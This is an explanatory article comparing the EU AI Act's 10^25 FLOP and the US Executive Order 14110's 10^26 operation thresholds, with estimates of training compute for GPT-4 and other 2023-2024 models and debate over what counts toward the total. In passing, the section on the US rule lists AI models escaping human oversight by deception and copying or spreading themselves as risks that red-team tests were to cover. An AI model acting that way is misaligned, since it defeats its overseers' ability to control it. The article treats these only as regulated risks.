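# The EU's 10^25 and the US 10^26 training-compute thresholds compared with the AI models of 2023 and 2024

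## What did the two thresholds say, and what did crossing them require?

Training-compute thresholds are legal lines that single out artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the US threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators agreed that December, sets the EU threshold at 10^25, a tenth as much. Researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and many other leading models of 2023 and 2024 lie between the two figures. Some critics therefore complained that the US threshold applied to almost no one, while others complained that the EU threshold covered too many models.

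The thresholds also differed in their legal effect. A company whose model crossed the US threshold had to report to the federal government. A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and unless the company can rebut that presumption, it has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

### Training compute

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Section 3 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a floating-point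 operation broadly as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers.

People easily confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. FLOP corresponds to the distance a car has covered and FLOP/s to its speed. Time connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

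The speed in this formula is what the chips sustain in practice, which is lower than their theoretical maximum because they spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another.

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so it would reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 29 days and the US 10^26 threshold in about 290. Reaching the US threshold in 29 days would take ten times as many chips, or chips ten times as fast. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU threshold is about 32 times that amount and the US threshold about 318 times.

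Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training a model. The developer can calculate the total by multiplication once it has decided the size of the model and its training data, or how many chips it will use and for how long. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, and some are discovered only after release. Both rules rely on these early estimates. The US order required developers to report planned training as well as training under way, and the EU's notification deadline can start as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold.

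The weakness of training compute as a measure is that it reflects how much computation went into a model rather than what the model can do. EU lawmakers acknowledged this in one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. They called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and wanted benchmarks and other indicators to supplement it.

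### The US rule

Section 4.2 of the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements within 90 days, which meant by 28 January 2024. The requirements concerned companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
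- has parameters numbering in the tens of billions or more;
- is usable in many different settings;
- performs well, or could with easy modification perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order's examples of dangerous tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human oversight by deception. Adding safeguards to the finished product did not exempt a model from the definition.

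A company would have trouble applying this definition to a model that it was still planning. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for the models and computing clusters subject to reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The figure of 10^26 was a stopgap until the Secretary had done so. The interim conditions covered

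- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one and roughly a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

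The threshold for clusters was a computing speed rather than a total number of operations. Morrison Foerster calculated that it corresponded to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the 16-bit precision common in training. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they had not trained a model on it.

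The order used the same figures again in the part of section 4.2 on cloud computing. That part required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary decided which models had that potential, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the speed condition.

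The developer of a dual-use foundation model had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. It had to describe current or planned training, including how it protected the training process, physically and digitally, against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights and how it protected them; anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and describe the measures it had taken in response.

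The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself. Section 4.2 did not require developers to obtain a licence, meet a particular safety standard or hold back a model with poor test results.

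The reporting duties applied to dual-use foundation models, whose definition depends on dangerous capabilities, but the interim conditions mentioned only compute and the type of data. This left unclear whether a model above a threshold also had to meet the definition. Morrison Foerster thought that any model above either figure probably counted automatically as a dual-use foundation model. This reading makes the general threshold simple to apply. It fits the biological threshold less well, because the definition also requires "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained on protein sequences hardly learns from broad data and may have far fewer parameters.

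The firm also expected some developers to be tempted to stop just below the thresholds. It pointed to Nvidia, which had designed chips to fall just under the limits in US export controls.

The reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to issue it, and it was debatable whether this Act did. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security, critical infrastructure protection and emergency preparedness, which helps the government's case. But Morrison Foerster left open whether that definition covered compulsory disclosures about commercial AI models. The planned rules for cloud companies rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers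 Act.

The US threshold rested on an executive order, which any president can revoke. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### The EU rule

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and only new legislation can repeal it. Most of the Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which Article 3 defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines of the European Commission, the EU's executive, treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate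 language, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' repost of the official announcement.

The 10^25 threshold separates general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" from the rest of this group. Systemic risk, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial annotated copy of the law, is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

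Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Legally, a model's capabilities determine whether it belongs in the upper tier, and training compute is evidence of those capabilities. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still belongs there if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, and the most advanced models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. The compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

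The EU threshold applies to cumulative training compute. According to Recital 111, this includes the compute for all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first large training run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data and later training, the model exceeds the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^25, even though each part is below it. The US order contained no such list, and it counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The two thresholds therefore measure slightly different things, but the difference is small compared with the factor of ten between them.

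#### Notification and rebuttal

A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market, must notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must do so without delay and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot wait until the run ends to notify the Commission.

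With its notification, the provider may argue that its model should stay out of the upper tier, though the text allows this only in exceptional cases. The provider must show, with sufficiently substantiated arguments, that because of its specific characteristics the model does not present systemic risks, even though it meets the condition. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. The article gives no examples, but a good candidate might be a model whose developer used a lot of compute inefficiently and got mediocre capabilities.

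#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it on general-purpose models. It may also designate a model when it learns of one that presents systemic risks and whose provider has failed to notify the Commission.

Annex XIII to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for designation. Besides training compute, the Commission has to consider the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market and the number of registered end-users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access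 to it. This presumption does not settle the classification by itself, but it lets the Commission weigh how widely a model is used, which training compute does not measure.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

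#### Changing the number

Lawmakers described 10^25 in Recital 111 as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each veto a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

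#### Duties

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's compute. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. They lose the exemption when the model enters the upper tier, so crossing 10^25 adds more duties for them than for other providers.

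Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the development, the release or the use of the model;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
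- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks, which the US order's reporting rules did not. A US developer that found a dangerous capability in its model had to disclose the test result and whatever it had chosen to do about it. Article 55 leaves the details of mitigation open, and providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has adopted formal technical standards. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

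The European Commission confirms in its published answers to questions about the Act that these rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. US developers such as OpenAI therefore came within the scope of both regimes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, companies that modify or fine-tune someone else's model become providers, and take on a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases.

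### When each rule had legal force

The US threshold took effect quickly but did not last long, while almost twenty months passed between political agreement on the EU threshold and its first binding duties. The legislative dates in the following table come from the database European Sources Online. The starting dates of the EU duties come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

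| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to impose the US reporting requirements |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | The European Parliament and then the Council endorse the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, but not yet its duties for general-purpose models |
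| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over these providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

Throughout 2024, the US threshold was part of an order in force, while the EU threshold was part of a law that did not yet impose any duties on developers. The EU duties began more than six months after the US order ended, so the two thresholds never imposed duties on developers at the same time. Commentators nevertheless often compared them as if they were rival rules in effect together.

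The last date in the table matters most for the models of 2023 and 2024. Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the copy of the transitional rules on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In late 2026, the provider of a model from those years could therefore still be within the grace period, even if the model was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP.

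Providers of newer models faced no threat of a fine during the first year of their duties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes this year as a period of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, most of which had signed the code of practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for evaluation, and to require providers to take measures against risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission still intends to try dialogue first and to use these powers where dialogue proves insufficient.

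The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before these powers began, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or change Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 or Annex XIII.

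Two of the regulation's amendments concern related rules. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity by a formal implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also became the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or a company in its group. The regulation replaced the wording of the Commission's power to amend the threshold but left its term at five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic extension unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

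### The two rules compared

The US threshold triggered a reporting requirement, while the EU threshold creates a presumption that carries substantive duties. The EU rule applies at a lower level of compute and demands more of developers, but unlike the US rule, it lets them contest the presumption.

| | US threshold | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative |
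| Legal effect | Duty to report to the federal government | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, leading to classification as a model with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Disclose training plans, protection of weights and red-team results | Evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity |
| Escape for a model above the figure | No rebuttal procedure in section 4.2 | Provider may show that the model poses no systemic risk |
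| Models below the figure | Interim rule covered biological-sequence models above 10^23 | High-impact capabilities or a Commission decision can still bring a model in |
| Power to change the figure | Secretary of Commerce | Commission, subject to veto by the Parliament or the Council |
| Period of force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Duties since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |

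## How much compute did GPT-4 and its contemporaries use, and how is that known?

OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US threshold. Its estimates for most other leading models of 2023 and 2024 range from 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

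Few of these figures come from the developers. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been, but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. For such models, outsiders have to estimate compute from the size of the model and its training data, the chips used and the training time, or the model's test results.

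### Estimates from parameters and data

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the data through the model to get a prediction (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, add these up to get six operations per parameter for every token:

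training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper gives the same total, according to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database.

The formula leaves out some of the work of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission matters little here because Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

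### Estimates from hardware

The other direct method multiplies chips, sustained speed and time. The sustained speed is the chips' peak speed times their utilisation, the share of the peak that they achieve in practice:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives typical utilisation in large training runs as 30–50% of the chips' peak speed. That peak depends on the number format, since a chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second when each number uses half as many bits.

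#### The leaked figures for GPT-4

The figures for GPT-4 come from a leak. On 10 July 2023, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) for paying subscribers, describing the model using information gathered "from many sources". The details soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

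*GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces part of the leaked text, says that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32–36%. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the A100's peak speed as 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. With the middle of each range, the calculation is

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

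The low ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and the high ends 2.4 × 10^25. The total stated in the leaked text is about 2.15 × 10^25.

The leak also allows a check by the other method. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. But GPT-4 is reportedly a "mixture of experts", a model with many sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. It has 16 of these experts, each with about 111 billion parameters, and uses two at a time. Only the parameters in use add to the compute:

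6 × (2 × 1.11 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is somewhat low because it omits the parts of the model that process every token. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would wrongly put GPT-4 above the US threshold, at 1.4 × 10^26.

Both calculations use leaked numbers from the same source, so their agreement shows only that those numbers are consistent with one another. An earlier rumour, spread by the programmer George Hotz in June 2023, was that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, instead of sixteen of 111 billion. OpenAI has confirmed neither version.

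A little evidence comes from outside the leak. The start-up Inflection AI said in March 2024 that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Inflection had announced about 10^25 FLOP for the model's predecessor, and Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much. If the 40% figure and Epoch's assumption are both right, GPT-4 used at least about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Inflection was a competitor with no obvious access to OpenAI's records, and Epoch acknowledges that Inflection may have had a different figure for GPT-4 in mind.

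Epoch calls its figure for GPT-4 a rough estimate, based on much less information than it has for most models. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25.

#### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two direct methods on 23 models for which Epoch had both estimates, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that regulators use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

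Epoch estimated the training compute of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, from both the model's size and the hardware time used. The model's 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta also reported 6.4 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, which give 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP if utilisation was 43%. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 7.9 × 10^24. All three figures are below the EU threshold, but the hardware estimate is only 2% below it and depends on a utilisation rate that Epoch had to assume.

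### Estimates from benchmark scores

Some developers have revealed neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Researchers can then estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, because models trained with more compute generally score higher.

For each benchmark, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute was known. It then read off the compute that matched the score of a model such as Claude 3 Opus. Epoch used the median across all available benchmarks as its estimate.

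This method works only if the model turned compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used to draw the curves. Algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so curves based on old models would overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch therefore left out models that were less efficient than the Llama 3 family. It also did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering a question.

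To measure the error, Epoch repeatedly removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch removed the whole Llama 3 family from its data, it estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24, more than three times too high. Of the seven estimates Epoch lists, five were too high and two were too low. Seven estimates are too few to prove a bias, but they are a reason to be careful with benchmark estimates slightly above 10^25.

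### Estimates for the main models

The table below covers ten prominent models at or above the EU threshold and two just below it. The estimates and confidence labels are Epoch's. "Confident" means Epoch is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its estimate. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative".

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of EU threshold | Multiple of US threshold | Main basis of the estimate | Confidence |
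|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 | 0.50 | Benchmarks and hardware | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 | Developer's figure; parameters and data | Confident |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 | Benchmarks | Speculative |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 0.36 | Benchmarks | Speculative |
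| Grok-2 | xAI, August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 | 0.30 | Developer's comparisons with other models | Confident |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 | Hardware, from leaked figures | Speculative |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia, June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 0.18 | Parameters and data | Confident |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 0.16 | Benchmarks | Speculative |
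| Mistral Large | Mistral AI, February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.11 | Reported cost of training | Likely |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI, November 2023 | about 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Developer's figure | Confident |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta, April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 0.79 | 0.08 | Parameters and data; hardware | Confident |
| PaLM 2 | Google, May 2023 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 0.73 | 0.07 | Parameters and data, from leaked figures | Likely |

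Developers published total training compute for only two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Nvidia published the number of parameters and training tokens for Nemotron-4 340B, and Meta did the same for Llama 3 70B, so anyone can calculate the compute for those two. The other eight figures depend on leaks, press reports, benchmark scores or remarks by company leaders.

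The confidence labels are only a rough guide. Each describes whichever is least certain of Epoch's values for a model's compute, parameters and training data size. GPT-4 is labelled "speculative", but the interval that Epoch calculated for its compute is far narrower than a factor of 31 in each direction. The label for Grok-2 seems to overstate the certainty of its compute estimate. Elon Musk's company xAI said that Grok-2 had used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 had used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch estimated Grok-3's compute from its training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and used the two statements to derive a figure for Grok-2, so any error in the Grok-3 estimate or in xAI's ratio carries over.

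### Which models could be on the other side of a threshold?

#### The US threshold

GPT-4 is very unlikely to have crossed the US threshold, because the top of Epoch's interval is less than half of 10^26. It is even clearer that Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B stayed below the threshold, because their developers published the numbers needed to determine their training compute.

The benchmark estimates are less certain. If GPT-4o used 2.2 times as much compute as Epoch estimates, its total was 8.4 × 10^25, still below the US threshold. An error by a factor of five, the far end of the range in Epoch's test, would put it above the threshold, at 1.9 × 10^26.

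The same range of error applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Separately, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch used a similar remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to derive a compute range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers almost exactly the gap between the two thresholds.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest estimate in the table and is the most likely of these models to have crossed the US threshold of 10^26. Epoch based the estimate on the model's benchmark scores and what it calls "guesstimates" about the hardware. The estimate is about half the threshold, and the average error of benchmark-based estimates is large enough to make up the difference.

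The hardware gives some idea of how plausible this is. Epoch's database records 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the model, each with a peak speed of roughly 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 5 × 10^25 operations in about three months and 10^26 in about six. Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last two to four months, and they give a range for language-model utilisation that tops out at around 60%. To reach 10^26, Google would have needed either an unusually long run or four months at the top of that range. Both are possible, but the evidence favours a total below the US threshold.

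#### The EU threshold

Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the EU threshold, and Nemotron-4 340B very probably is too. Even if the estimate for Nemotron were too high by a factor of 1.4, the average gap between the two direct methods, the model would still have used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

GPT-4 is probably above the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the bottom of Epoch's interval is below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a one in ten chance that GPT-4 used less compute than the threshold. This calculation assumes that Epoch's interval is accurate, and the interval depends heavily on the leak.

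Claude 3 Opus is harder to classify. Dividing its estimate by the average benchmark error of 2.2 gives 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch adds that the model is known to have used about as much compute as GPT-4, which makes a figure above the threshold more likely, but GPT-4's figure is also an uncertain estimate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would remain above the threshold if their estimates were divided by 2.2.

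The estimate for Mistral Large starts from a *Wall Street Journal* report that the French company Mistral AI had spent less than €20 million on training. Epoch assumes a price of €1.90 per H100-hour, at which €20 million would buy about 10.5 million hours. Assuming 30% utilisation, that gives 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. With the other assumptions unchanged, the model would fall below the EU threshold if Mistral had spent less than about €17.8 million, or if utilisation had been below 27%. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25. The evidence does not settle whether the model is above or below the threshold.

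Inflection-2 is a borderline case because its developer announced its training compute as "~10²⁵ FLOPs", and the AI Act's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler counted it as the one model available in the EU that had officially crossed the threshold by July 2024, but the published figure is too rounded to confirm that. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, is a much better example of a model above the threshold.

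### What counts as training compute?

These estimates don't settle which computations belong in the total. Epoch's figures cover pre-training, including that of any existing model the developer built on. Its database records fine-tuning separately. The AI Act's definition, in Recital 111, also covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

#### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it issued that July, explain how it interprets this definition. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes

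- all training that directly changes the model's parameters, both before and after the end of pre-training;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including any samples that the developer throws away;
- the training of other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point.

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must therefore count the compute for all 100.

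The provider can leave out

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them;
- the training of a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

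These rules help with a problem raised in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Under the guidelines, providers should count the forward passes that generate the data. In the closely related case of distillation, they don't have to count the compute used to train the parent model.

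#### The case for counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler argue against the wide definition and would count only pre-training. They give three reasons.

- Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance that justify compute thresholds in the first place, describe pre-training. There is no comparable evidence for cumulative compute.
- Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model for which fine-tuning took twice as much as pre-training.
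- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring the total again for every version would be a heavy burden.

Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can greatly improve a model, and cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But if a developer achieves that improvement with 1% more compute, adding the 1% to the total hardly reflects it. Heim and Koessler would instead account for post-training when choosing the threshold and when evaluating the finished model.

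Their second reason has weakened since 2024. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, a shift they say they would probably not have anticipated a year earlier. If regulators counted only pre-training, developers could move more of their compute into later stages without getting closer to the threshold.

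The 2025 study therefore recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters. To limit paperwork, developers would not have to track minor operations in detail if together they made up less than 20% of the total.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about which synthetic data to count. They would exclude data that other developers could reuse, because it resembles an ordinary dataset and an auditor would struggle to tell which model had generated it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting it. The Commission exempts only publicly accessible data, so a developer has to count the private synthetic data that Erben and colleagues would mostly exclude.

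#### How much the definition changes the estimates

For most of the models in the table, fine-tuning adds little to the total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute for pre-training. Some later steps use far less compute. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B, which is based on the same Llama model, was further trained on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

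If every developer in the table had instead used a fifth of its total compute for post-training, as DeepSeek did for R1, each total would be 1.25 times the pre-training compute. GPT-4 would rise to 2.6 × 10^25 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 6.3 × 10^25, both still below the US threshold. Llama 3 70B would reach 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. Inflection-2 is so close to the EU threshold that an extra 1% could decide its status if the announced figure covered only pre-training.

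Synthetic data could have a larger effect, because generating it can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If a developer keeps only one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. If the generating model is as large as the new one, and a tenth of the new model's training data is generated this way, total compute rises by a third. That would take a model like Llama 3 70B from 7.9 × 10^24 to about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. The same increase would not take any model in the table over the US threshold.

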